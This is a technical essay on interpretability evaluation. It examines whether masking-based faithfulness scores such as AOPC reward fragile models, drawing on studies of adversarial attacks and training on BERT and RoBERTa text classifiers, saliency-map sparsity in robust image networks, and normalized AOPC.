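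In the first version of *Faithful to Whom?*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) wrote that assessing interpretability with a measure that penalizes robustness, without considering the dataset, is not theoretically sound. The revision says only that it is important to consider the dataset. The stronger wording seems fair for the Wikipedia comments, where a perfect classifier would get a terrible score. For film reviews, where removing the praise can remove the reason for a positive label, the weaker wording is about right.

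### Scores on texts that have fooled the model

If masking scores reward fragility, they should be especially high on texts where the model has just been shown to be fragile. Crothers and colleagues measured fidelity on texts that four attacks had altered successfully:

- DeepWordBug misspells important words, turning "amateurish" into "aateurish", for instance.
- HotFlip uses the model's gradients to choose which characters to change.
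- TextFooler replaces important words with synonyms.
- Genetic also swaps words for similar ones, but searches for good combinations with an evolutionary algorithm.

Testing the eight classifiers against four attacks gives 32 comparisons, and fidelity was higher on the attacked texts than on ordinary ones in 29 of them. BERT's score on film reviews, for example, rose from 49.1 to 87.9 after TextFooler altered them. All three exceptions involve the RoBERTa classifier for climate tweets, which already had the highest score on ordinary text.

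They argue that this happens because an attack is designed to change as few words as possible, which makes the wrong prediction depend on those few words. The explanation identifies them, and masking them returns the model to its original answer. Fidelity therefore tends to be highest on texts that the model gets wrong.

People who favour large drops can accept this. The prediction does depend on one or two words, and the explanation has found them, so a high score is correct for that prediction. It would also help someone investigating the attack, a use Crothers and colleagues recommend. But it isn't a reason to prefer models that score highly. If a single misspelling decides a model's answer, that answer is easy to explain, but most developers would still want to fix the model.

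### Adversarial training did not lower the scores

Adversarial training is a more direct test. If masking scores penalize robust models, training a model to resist attacks should lower its score.

Crothers and colleagues trained 32 new models, one for each combination of the two architectures, four datasets and four attacks. Each training set was half original and half attacked texts. The team tuned the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the number of passes through the data (up to five), and kept the settings with the best F1 on held-out data. The table gives masking fidelity on clean (unattacked) texts.

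| Trained against | BERT, film | BERT, climate | BERT, Wikipedia | BERT, Civil | RoBERTa, film | RoBERTa, climate | RoBERTa, Wikipedia | RoBERTa, Civil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.1 | 67.8 | 30.4 | 10.3 | 45.5 | 72.2 | 11.8 | 5.0 |
| DeepWordBug | 49.9 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 80.5 | 49.2 | 72.4 | 51.4 | 84.6 |
| TextFooler | 45.4 | 69.4 | 62.8 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 68.8 | 47.4 | 77.0 |
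| Genetic | 46.4 | 66.3 | 41.2 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 72.3 | 28.0 | 60.3 |
| HotFlip | 47.9 | 66.7 | 62.4 | 32.1 | 47.7 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 86.9 |

Crothers and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect on fidelity. That is true of the table as a whole, but the results differ by task. Fidelity rose in all 16 toxicity models, by 11 to 82 points. In the 16 models for film reviews and climate tweets, it rose in seven and fell in nine, never by more than 3.7 points. Changes that small are expected with samples of 200 texts. Crothers and colleagues do not comment on this split, so the interpretation that follows is not theirs.

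Neither half of the table shows the drop the thesis predicts. One reason may be that these models learned to resist edits to words, not masking. Training on thousands of misspelled insults may help a model handle new ones, but it teaches the model nothing about text full of placeholders. It is also unclear how robust the models became, since the published tables do not include attack success rates after training.

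The thesis has more support on attacked texts, at least for film reviews. For all eight film-review models, fidelity on these texts after training was lower than it had been on successful attacks before training, although for some the difference was only two or three points. With TextFooler training, for instance, BERT's fidelity fell from 87.9 to 77.5. One would expect such a drop if a few altered words no longer decide the prediction. But on climate tweets, fidelity fell for all four BERT models and rose for all four RoBERTa models, and it rose for some toxicity models and fell for others.

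### Why the toxicity scores rose

The difference between edits and masks can explain why clean-text fidelity didn't fall, but not why it rose so much in one kind of task. The make-up of the training data might explain the rise.

Asthana and colleagues attacked only toxic comments in their toxicity datasets, so the attacked half of each training set must have been originally toxic comments. In the Wikipedia data, the toxic share would have risen from about 9% to about 55%, assuming the original half kept its usual mix. If Crothers and colleagues kept the original labels, every comment that an attack had misspelled or strangely reworded was also labeled toxic. A model could then reduce its training error by learning that odd-looking text is toxic. Such a model would classify a harmless comment as toxic once it contained a few placeholders, so the prediction would flip early and fidelity would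 go up.

For film reviews and climate tweets, the attacks started from correctly classified texts of every class. Odd-looking text would therefore be a poor clue to the label, and the model would have no such shortcut to learn. This is consistent with there being no real change on those two datasets.

Comparing each toxicity model's fidelity on clean and attacked comments, both after training, gives some further support. The clean comments are mostly harmless, while the attacked ones were all originally toxic. If a model leans towards "toxic" when words are missing, its prediction should flip easily on the clean comments and hardly at all on the attacked ones.

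| Trained against | BERT, Wikipedia (clean / attacked) | BERT, Civil (clean / attacked) | RoBERTa, Wikipedia (clean / attacked) | RoBERTa, Civil (clean / attacked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 64.3 / 36.2 | 80.5 / 8.9 | 51.4 / 48.3 | 84.6 / 25.3 |
| TextFooler | 62.8 / 47.5 | 47.6 / 80.7 | 47.4 / 52.0 | 77.0 / 20.1 |
| Genetic | 41.2 / 86.0 | 41.7 / 75.2 | 28.0 / 57.9 | 60.3 / 40.0 |
| HotFlip | 62.4 / 60.8 | 32.1 / 59.9 | 61.3 / 24.1 | 86.9 / 1.0 |

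The two sets of scores do tend to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of about −0.82 across the 16 models. The clearest case is the RoBERTa model trained against HotFlip on Civil Comments. Masking 13% of the tokens was enough, on average, to flip its prediction on a clean comment, but masking almost never flipped its prediction on an attacked one. A strong bias towards predicting "toxic" would produce this pattern.

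Four of the BERT models fit less well. For example, the one trained against Genetic on Wikipedia comments scores 86.0 on attacked texts, so it seems to lean towards "harmless" when words are missing, yet its clean-text score rose. Perhaps training on mostly toxic comments had led it to label some intact harmless comments as toxic, and masking flipped them back. Feeding each model a text made up only of placeholders, and reporting flips separately for harmless and toxic comments, would show which explanation is right.

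Whatever the cause, the higher scores on Wikipedia comments are hard to interpret as signs of better explanations or more interpretable models. All eight adversarially trained models score between 28 and 64, but a perfect classifier could score no higher than about 9. A model can exceed that limit only by misclassifying masked harmless comments or intact ones.

So the adversarial training results don't support the simple claim that robust models get lower masking scores. They better support a different complaint, that the score can jump by 80 points because of how a model happens to treat damaged text. This also limits what we can conclude from Yoo and Qi's small rises in AOPC after adversarial training, since they used sentiment data, where Crothers and colleagues found almost no change.

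### Models that differ only in their starting point

Crothers and colleagues also distrust comparisons of masking scores between models. They say that identical models with similar accuracy can get dramatically different scores because of their random initial weights. If so, a difference between two models' scores may have nothing to do with their architecture or training method.

They cite *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) for this claim, but its results support a slightly weaker one. Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers on top of the same pretrained language model, with the same data and settings, varying only the initial values of the classification head, the small set of layers that turns the language model's output into a prediction. They did this for four language models and four datasets, and the two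 classifiers in each pair agreed on 88% to 98% of their predictions.

Their explanations agreed much less. Zafar and colleagues took the top quarter of the tokens in each explanation and divided the number that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either. With integrated gradients, this overlap averaged 56%, so about 72% of the tokens in one list were also in the other. In one film review, both classifiers predicted "positive", but the lists had only "at" and "yarn" in common. One included "substance", "coloring" and "movie", and the other "heart", "suspense" and pieces of the word "deftly".

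Zafar and colleagues compare only explanations, though, and give no masking scores for the second member of each pair, so their paper doesn't show whether the scores differed too. Two classifiers could rely on different words and still need the same number of masks to flip their predictions. Redundancy, which Zafar and colleagues suggest as a possible cause, would allow this. If several words in a review praise the film, the two classifiers may rely on different ones, and both explanations could be right.

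Another of their experiments supports Crothers and colleagues better. They replaced the trained classification head with random values, so that the classifier knew nothing about the task, and measured how many tokens they had to mask before its prediction changed. Converted to masking fidelity, with integrated gradients as the explanation, BERT's results for guessing people's professions from their biographies were as follows:

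| | Trained | Random head |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 3% |
| Fidelity, words masked in the explanation's order | 76% | 83% |
| Fidelity, words masked in random order | 49% | 75% |

The random classifier gets the higher score even though it is useless. As the bottom row shows, its prediction changes easily whatever is masked, and any flip counts as a success, whatever the cause. The same thing happened in 12 of the 16 combinations of language model and dataset. This is some of the clearest evidence that masking fidelity rewards fragility, since nobody would choose the random classifier for being more interpretable.

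Subtracting the score for a random order helps a lot here. The trained classifier's explanation beats a random order by 27 points, while the random head's explanation beats it by only 8. Zafar and colleagues recommend using an untrained model as the baseline instead, and measuring fidelity on it before using fidelity to evaluate anything.

The random heads also show how much initial values can change the score. One head on RoBERTa predicted the same class for every IMDB review, whatever was masked, and had a fidelity of 0. Others scored better than trained classifiers. Training probably narrows this range a great deal because all the heads learn the same task, but Zafar and colleagues' figures don't show by how much.

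More recent work on random initialization has also studied explanations rather than masking scores. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 models for each task, changing only a random seed that set the order of the training data, the neurons switched off during training and the initial classification head. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the words. They measured how well each model's explanation correlated with the average of the others.

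In Loncour and colleagues' simplest task, every sentence had ten words and contained either "John" or "James", which determined its class. The explanations were almost identical across models, and nearly all the credit went to the name. They then replaced "James" with a random word, so only the absence of "John" defined the second class. The models still classified every sentence correctly, but for that class the correlation between their explanations dropped to about 0.7. Those sentences no longer contained a word that identified their class, and the credit spread across the whole sentence, with slightly more at the beginning, at the end and around the replaced word.

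Harmless comments are one such class, since they are harmless mostly because they contain nothing toxic. A faithful explanation therefore can't single out a particular word, and removing any one word shouldn't change the prediction. Both count as failures under masking scores. Roughly nine in ten comments in the Wikipedia data are harmless, so differences between models' scores there may depend more on how the models handle the absence of evidence of toxicity than on how they use such evidence when it is present.

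In the later journal version of their paper, Crothers and colleagues compare classifiers built on different pretrained language models. They report that classifiers built on FairBERTa consistently have lower masking scores than those built on RoBERTa, although they are about equally good at their tasks. FairBERTa's developers altered references to demographic groups in its pretraining text to weaken unwanted associations. The lower scores would be expected if fairness training made models rely less on a few telling words, but BERT-CDA, a version of BERT also trained for fairness, tends to have higher scores than ordinary BERT.

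They infer that any effect of fairness training is probably outweighed by quirks that a pretrained model passes on to every classifier built from it. This is plausible, and it would explain how a gap can recur across several tasks without reflecting a difference in interpretability. But with only one pretrained model of each kind, we can't separate the quirks of a single training run from real effects of the data or method, which may differ between RoBERTa and BERT. Separating them would take several copies of each model, pretrained from different random seeds, which would also show how much of the gap between BERT and RoBERTa is due to chance.

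## The case that robust image models are easier to explain

Adversarial training had no consistent effect on the masking scores of text classifiers, but it visibly changes the gradient maps of image classifiers. Researchers often explain image classifiers with these maps, in which each pixel's brightness shows how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in that pixel. An ordinary network's map tends to look like static, but after adversarial training the outline of the object often appears.

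Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) first described this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, as an unexpected benefit of robustness. People ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network that has learned to ignore them should rely on features closer to the ones people use. If that is right, robustness and interpretability support each other, and a score that penalizes robustness is probably flawed.

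### Fewer, stronger features

Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial problem in which ordinary and robust classifiers rely on different features. The label is +1 or −1, and one feature equals the label 95% of the time. Every other feature is mostly noise, with an average slightly above zero for one class and slightly below for the other. Suppose there are 10,000 of these noisy features, with averages of ±0.04 and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that adds them up is right more than 99.99% of the time, because the noise cancels out. But an attacker who shifts each one by 0.08 toward the other class makes the classifier almost always wrong.

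Adversarial training produces a classifier that depends on the reliable feature instead. A common type of linear classifier trained this way is provably right 95% of the time, with or without an attack, as long as the attacker shifts each feature by less than 1. Accuracy drops by about five points, but an exact explanation has to name only one feature instead of 10,000.

The robust classifier would get the higher masking score, like the text classifier that relied on one word instead of ten. This is the opposite of the penalty that Crothers and colleagues describe, and it is possible because a model can resist small changes to every feature without resisting the loss of a few.

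Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar shift in real image networks. They made gradient maps for ordinary and adversarially trained networks, averaging each map over 100 noisy copies of the image. The adversarially trained networks' maps were sparser (fewer pixels stood out) and followed the contours of objects.

They also tested the networks without maps. They repainted test photographs in other styles, which destroys most of the texture but keeps the shapes. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ordinary network kept 7.3% of its correct answers after the repainting, and the best adversarially trained network kept 21.1%. Because adversarial training lowers accuracy, they also included an undertrained ordinary network, which kept 7.2%. On another dataset, Caltech-256, the ordinary network kept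 16.8%, the best adversarially trained network 22.5%, and the undertrained network 9.8%. So the contours in the maps seem to reflect a real difference in what the networks use.

Robust networks aren't necessarily simple inside. According to *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020), their hidden neurons detect low-level features and aren't strongly biased toward either shape or texture. A network's answers can therefore be biased toward shape even if its individual neurons don't each recognize a shape.

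### Distance from the decision boundary

Why should a robust network's gradient look like the image? Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start with a linear classifier that computes the score w · x, the sum of each pixel value times its weight, and predicts a class from the sign. They measure robustness as the distance from the image x to the nearest point where the prediction changes:

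ρ(x) = |w · x| / ‖w‖

The gradient of the score is w, so they define the alignment between the image and its gradient map g as

α(x) = |x · g| / ‖g‖

For this classifier, both quantities equal the length of x times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between x and w. If the image stays the same, the only way to move the boundary farther away is to turn w towards the image (or directly away from it), which makes the gradient map look more like the image.

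The equality also holds for many neural networks without bias terms, the constants that a network adds to its internal sums. Doubling the input to such a network doubles the score, so the score equals x · g exactly. With several classes, the equality applies to the difference between the scores of the predicted class and the class with the nearest boundary. The distance to that boundary is an estimate that treats the scores as linear around the image. Bias terms weaken the link because they can move the boundary farther away without changing the gradient's direction.

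Model B from the ten-word review is more robust than Model A, but its explanation is no better. If every word has an input value of 1, both models have the gradient (+3, +2, −1 and seven zeros), whose length is √14, or about 3.74. Model A's total is 4, so its distance from the boundary and its alignment are both 4 / 3.74 = 1.07. Model B has a head start of 2, which raises its total to 6 and its distance to 1.60, but its alignment is still 1.07.

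To test the argument on real networks, Etmann and colleagues made them more robust by penalizing large gradients during training. They trained 16 networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet's photographs with seven penalty strengths. The median alignment rose with the median distance on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

The results for single images are weaker. Distance and alignment were closely correlated on MNIST, but there was no visible correlation on ImageNet. The median of x · g / ‖g‖ was also close to zero on ImageNet, so the gradient pointed against the photograph about as often as with it. More robust networks have better-aligned maps on the whole, but a single photograph's distance to the boundary doesn't predict how closely its map will resemble it.

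Etmann and colleagues also warn against equating alignment with interpretability. Black pixels in MNIST have the value zero, so they add nothing to x · g even when the network relies on them being black. Shifting or rescaling the pixel values also changes the alignment.

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer a different explanation, based on the kind of change a network resists. They divide a picture into a signal, such as a bird, and a distractor, such as the background. A classifier with the lowest possible error doesn't need to respond to the distractor, so its gradient should fall on the bird. They prove that, for very small random noise, gradients stay close to the directions in which realistic images vary if and only if the network is more robust to changes in other directions. In their account, a network can also be too robust.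 If it ignored changes to the bird as well as the background, it couldn't recognize birds.

An experiment by Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, fits this account. They trained a generative model on each of three image datasets and used its reconstructions to estimate how far an attacked image was from a realistic one. Attacked images were closer to realistic ones when the attacked network had been adversarially trained, and closer still when the attacks used in training were stronger.

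Training a network to keep its explanations stable can also make its predictions robust, as Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*. Suppose a network gives "monkey" a score of 5 and "fish" a score of 1, and each class has an attribution map that adds up to its score. An attack that makes "fish" win must close a gap of 4, so the two maps together must change by at least 4. If training keeps their total change below 4, the attack fails. Their defence did better than adversarial training against large attacks. However, because the maps add up to the scores, penalizing changes to the maps partly penalizes changes to the scores, so the stable predictions aren't surprising. The result doesn't show that the explanations became more accurate.

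### Why training against per-pixel attacks gives sparse gradients

Alignment explains why a map might resemble the image, but not why so few pixels stand out. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a theorem about this. The argument runs as follows:

1. Adversarial training minimizes the error on the worst input within a distance ε of each training image. Lunk and colleagues study a close relative, which minimizes the ordinary error plus a penalty. The penalty measures how far an attack of size ε can push the output towards the wrong class.
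2. When ε is tiny, the output is almost linear around the image. Changing the pixels by δ₁, δ₂ and so on changes the output by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i.
3. Suppose the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. The worst attack moves each pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and changes the output by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …).
4. The penalty therefore becomes ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, averaged over the data. Penalties of this form favour solutions in which most of the values are zero or close to it.

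The last step is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where the gradient for every image equals the weights, so the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The theorem also has a complexity term, which for a linear classifier is proportional to the length of the weight vector. Statisticians have long used this combination to select a few useful features from many.

Suppose a linear classifier with no bias term must give a score of 4 to an image with two pixels, whose values are 2 and 1. The classifier could put all its weight on the brighter pixel or spread the weight over both.

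| | All on one pixel: (2, 0) | Spread: (1.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the image | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| Length of the weight vector | 2.00 | 1.79 |
| Change per pixel needed to reach the boundary | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Straight-line distance to the boundary | 2.00 | 2.24 |

The sparse weights protect better against an attacker who can change each pixel only by a limited amount. The spread weights protect better against an attacker whose total change is limited in straight-line distance, and they are exactly proportional to the image. Training against per-pixel attacks should therefore produce sparser maps, and training against straight-line attacks should produce maps that look more like the image. Kim and colleagues saw roughly this on CIFAR-10, where per-pixel training gave very sparse but broken-up maps and straight-line training gave smoother, less sparse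 ones. A "cleaner" map can therefore mean a sparser map or one that looks more like the image, depending on the attack used in training.

The theorem covers two-layer networks that sort inputs into two classes. As the numbers of training examples and neurons grow to infinity and the attack size and weight decay shrink to zero at matching rates, a subsequence of the trained networks approaches a classifier with the lowest achievable error. If several classifiers share that error, the limit is one that minimizes the average sum of absolute gradients plus the complexity term.

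The theorem's setting differs from practice, where networks are deep and attacks have a fixed size. Its version of training also matches ordinary adversarial training only for certain measures of error, which don't include cross-entropy, the usual one. But Lunk and colleagues got very similar results from the two methods with cross-entropy.

They measured sparsity with a formula by Hoyer, where d is the number of values in the map:

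Hoyer sparsity = (√d − (sum of absolute values) / (length of g)) / (√d − 1)

The score is 0 when all the values in a map have the same size and 1 when only one of them isn't zero. For two-layer networks that told frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, it was about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with the penalty. The increases are real, but a map of random numbers drawn from a bell curve would score about 0.21 at this image size, so you can't tell from a score of 0.20 alone whether a map picks out a ship or shows nothing.

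In deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, sparsity rose with the size of the per-pixel attacks used in training. Lunk and colleagues also counted how many gradient values fell below a fixed cutoff, but that count rises whenever all the gradients shrink, and robust training is meant to shrink them. Hoyer's formula doesn't have this problem, because multiplying the whole map by a constant doesn't change the result. Most of the gradient values were very close to zero, but few were exactly zero. Training against straight-line attacks reduced Hoyer sparsity somewhat, as the two-pixel example would suggest.

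The size of the effect varies a lot. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured sparsity with the Gini index. Adversarial training raised it from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On ImageNette it also cut accuracy from 96.3% to 70.8%. They treat sparsity, stability and faithfulness as separate requirements, and found that maps could become sparser but less stable relative to the network's output.

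### Clean maps and faithful maps

A map can be sparse, or look like the object, without showing what the network used. Kim and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing Guided Backpropagation, a method that changes how gradients pass back through the network. It produces sharp pictures, but other researchers have proved that it partly reconstructs the image regardless of what the network decided, so people who judge such maps by eye are judging how plausible they look.

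Plain gradients are less open to this objection because they are by definition a property of the network. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) note in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* that randomizing the network's weights or training labels changes the plain gradient map, as it should, and that several better-looking methods fail this basic check. But a gradient can miss the pixels that produced the prediction, as happens when the output has levelled off.

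A clear gradient map also does not show that the network has found evidence for a class. Lunk and colleagues computed gradients for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird. The adversarially trained networks again gave sparser and more structured maps than the ordinary network, although the photograph contained neither object. The maps may correctly show which pixels would affect the "goldfish" score, but a user could easily mistake them for evidence of a goldfish.

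Kim and colleagues therefore tested whether the maps of robust networks contain better information. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks of increasing size and used each network's gradients to rank the pixels in every image. In two tests of these rankings, they masked pixels throughout the dataset and trained new networks on the masked images. If a ranking is good, masking the top-ranked pixels should make the new networks much less accurate, while masking the lowest-ranked pixels should reduce accuracy only slightly. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels, trained three new networks at each level, and subtracted the result for a random ranking.

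Stronger training attacks gave better scores in nearly every setting. The exception was the plain gradient of networks trained against straight-line attacks, in the test that masks low-ranked pixels. Multiplying each gradient by its pixel value gave better scores than the gradient alone, and with this method stronger training attacks gave better scores in every setting.

As the gradient scores rose, accuracy on ordinary images fell almost steadily, with the same exception. Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training isn't a perfect way to get interpretable gradients, and suggest combining it with more elaborate explanation methods. The trade-off also makes the benefit of robust networks harder to judge, because a developer who accepts a less accurate network for its more readable gradients may get better explanations, but the predictions being explained are worse.

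Pruning a network, which means removing some of its weights, can improve such scores more than adversarial training does. *Smaller is Better* (2025) compared pruned image classifiers with ordinary and adversarially trained ones. Stronger adversarial training made the maps less noisy and somewhat more faithful, but nearly all the pruned networks did better. The faithfulness test, ROAD, measures how steeply accuracy falls as the top-ranked pixels are removed, so the pruned networks might have scored better only because they coped worse with missing pixels.

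### Images with a known answer

The clearest evidence for robust networks comes from images in which the researchers knew where the relevant pixels were. Shah and colleagues made a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which each image had two square blocks, one above the other. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class. The other held the same pattern of lines in every image, so it carried no information about the class. The digit was equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

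Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Blanking out the uninformative block left almost every prediction unchanged, which confirmed that the networks relied on the digit. Yet the gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues got the same results with other pairs of digits and with all ten.

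They attribute the difference to what they call feature leakage. An ordinary network has learned that a digit may appear in either position, so its gradient also highlights the place where the digit appears in other images. To test this, they always put the digit at the top. The gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted the digit and little of the other block, as the hypothesis predicts.

In a simpler version, each input had ten numbers. One of the first five carried the label, its position varied from input to input, and the rest were zero. They proved that leakage occurs here for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, because some best-separating classifier has an equally large gradient at all five possible positions. A real network with 10,000 hidden neurons behaved the same way after ordinary training. After adversarial training, its gradient picked out the position that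 held the label. Both networks classified every test input correctly.

These experiments answer the objection that the maps of robust networks only look better. The highlighted pixels were the right ones, and the researchers knew this without asking anyone to judge the pictures. But the experiments don't show that the ordinary network had more complicated reasons for its predictions. Both networks relied on the digit, and blanking out each block in turn would have shown this for either one. The robust network was easier to explain with gradients, but not necessarily with other methods.

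The ordinary network's gradient correctly shows that a tiny change in the uninformative block affects the output, perhaps because the change makes the block look slightly more like a digit. But it is a mistake to read that sensitivity as a list of the pixels behind the current prediction. Adversarial training makes this reading safer, since the network learns not to react to tiny changes where there is no digit.

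Ordinary photographs have no planted blocks, but researchers can check whether a map locates the labelled object, as *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) does. Shah and colleagues instead trained one new network on only the top-ranked pixels of each image and another on only the bottom-ranked pixels, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A positive difference means the gradient ranked the more useful pixels higher.

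Adversarially trained networks had positive results on all four datasets, and the results were larger when the training attacks were stronger. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever the new networks were given less than about 40% of the pixels, meaning that the pixels the gradient ranked lowest were more useful than the ones it ranked highest. With three other architectures and 20% of the pixels, the results were about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points for ordinary training and roughly 15 for adversarial training.

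This test assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original. Shah and colleagues add that it can't judge a ranking when the image is fully redundant, because every pixel is then equally useful. They also ran the comparison without training new networks. The gradients of ordinary ResNets still failed, but those of ordinary fully connected networks passed. With retraining, the fully connected networks' gradients had done no better than random rankings at most masking levels on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. For these simpler networks, whether ordinary gradients pass depends on how the test handles masked images.

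## Whether the size of the drop describes the explanation or the model

In the ten-word review, Model B's bias toward one class lowered its masking scores, even though its explanation was exactly right. Edin and colleagues show that a model's AOPC also depends on how many features the model relies on and how it combines them. Their example models are so small that anyone can check the scores by hand.

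### Perfect explanations with unequal scores

Two of their models are linear. Each has four features that are either present or absent, and adds up the fixed weights of those present. The spread model has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the concentrated model has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With all four features present, both output 1.0. The weights are the exact attributions, so no explanation could be more faithful. The table shows how far each output has fallen after each feature is masked, starting with the largest weight.

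| Features masked | Spread model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Two | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Three | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Four | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (comprehensiveness) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The concentrated model also scores better on sufficiency, at 0.35 versus 0.50 for the spread model (lower is better). Subtracting the score for a random order doesn't remove the gap in comprehensiveness. Both models average 0.625 over all orders, so a perfect explanation scores 0.125 above chance on the spread model and 0.275 above chance on the concentrated one.

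Edin and colleagues regard this gap as an error because a measure of faithfulness should give two perfect explanations the same score. Chen and Ji, who treat interpretability as a property of the model, could reply that the concentrated model deserves its higher score because one feature accounts for most of its output. The disagreement is about what the score is for, so arithmetic alone can't settle it. Edin and colleagues' other two models are harder to reconcile with either view.

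### Models that differ only in how they combine features

In these models, the features come in pairs:

OR model: 0.7 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ or x₄)

AND model: 0.7 × (x₁ and x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ and x₄)

A pair counts in the OR model if at least one of its features is present, and in the AND model only if both are. Both models output 1.0 when all four features are present.

Edin and colleagues tried every masking order to find the highest and lowest AOPC any explanation could get. For the OR model, the most damaging order masks x₁ and x₂ first. The output falls by 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, an average of 0.60. For the AND model, the most damaging order starts with one feature from each pair, and the output falls by 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.925. The least damaging orders give 0.325 for the OR model and 0.65 for the AND model. The worst explanation of the AND model therefore scores higher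 (0.65) than the best explanation of the OR model (0.60).

They give only these limits and don't score any particular explanation, so the calculation that follows isn't theirs. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can join. In the OR model, x₁ adds 0.7 only if it joins before x₂. In the AND model, it adds 0.7 only if it joins after x₂. Each happens in half of the orders, so x₁ gets 0.35 in both models. The full attribution is the same for both: 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15.

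| Masking in the order of the Shapley values | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Lowest possible AOPC | 0.325 | 0.65 |
| Highest possible AOPC | 0.60 | 0.925 |
| AOPC rescaled so that the limits become 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Raw AOPC puts the AND model well ahead, and rescaling reverses the order. The AND model's raw lead can't come from relying on fewer features, because the Shapley values assign the same credit to the same features in both models. This weakens Chen and Ji's possible reply. Raw AOPC is a poor measure even of how few features a model relies on, because it also depends on whether features can replace each other or only work together.

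The rescaled score isn't neutral either, because the AND model scores below 1.00 even though its Shapley values are correct. Once x₁ is masked, masking x₂ does no further damage, so the most damaging order masks a feature from the other pair next. To score 1.00, an explanation would have to rank x₃ or x₄ above x₁ or x₂, which each have more than twice as much credit. The results reverse for sufficiency, where the OR model does better on the raw scores (0.40 versus 0.65) and the AND model does better on the rescaled scores (0.00 versus 0.27).

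### Rescaling to the range each model allows

Edin and colleagues propose this rescaling for real models, under the name of normalized AOPC:

Normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The lowest and highest values are the limits for one model on one input. This version of the formula comes from the paper's algorithm. The equation in the main text subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which must be a misprint, since it would make every score zero or negative.

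If a model adds up contributions, masking the largest ones first lowers the total as fast as possible at every step. A correct ranking therefore gets a normalized score of 1.00, even if the model then passes the total through a logistic curve. In the ten-word review, AOPC can range from 0.04 to 0.64 for Model A and from 0.01 to 0.23 for Model B. The correct explanation reaches the top of both ranges, so normalization removes the whole gap in scores between a fragile model and a robust one.

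A simpler correction wouldn't do this. In their REGEX experiments, Li and colleagues divided each drop by the drop when all the words are removed. That drop is exactly 1.0 for all four of Edin and colleagues' small models, so dividing by it doesn't change their scores. When applied to AOPC in the ten-word review, the division overcorrects, giving Model A 1.34 and Model B 1.96 even though their explanations are equally good.

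Finding the limits takes much more computing than finding the score. AOPC for one explanation needs N runs of the model, where N is the number of features. Exact normalization tries all N! orders of the features, which is about 479 million for a twelve-word text. Those orders share only 4,096 different masked texts, so a program that stored the model's output for each one would need far fewer runs. But the number of masked texts doubles with every extra word, so computing exact limits is still impractical for most reviews.

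For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up masking orders step by step and keeps only the best B at each step:

1. Mask each feature on its own, and keep the B choices that lower the output most.
2. Extend each of these with every feature not yet masked, and keep the B orders with the largest total drop so far.
3. Continue until no features are left, and divide the largest total by N to get the upper limit.
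4. Repeat the search, keeping the smallest drops, to get the lower limit.

This takes about B × N² runs. With B = 5, the computation for BERT on an A100 data-centre graphics processor took about a minute for a text of 100 features and about ten minutes for one of 512 tokens. The limits don't depend on the explanation, so researchers can reuse them for every explanation method they test on that model and text.

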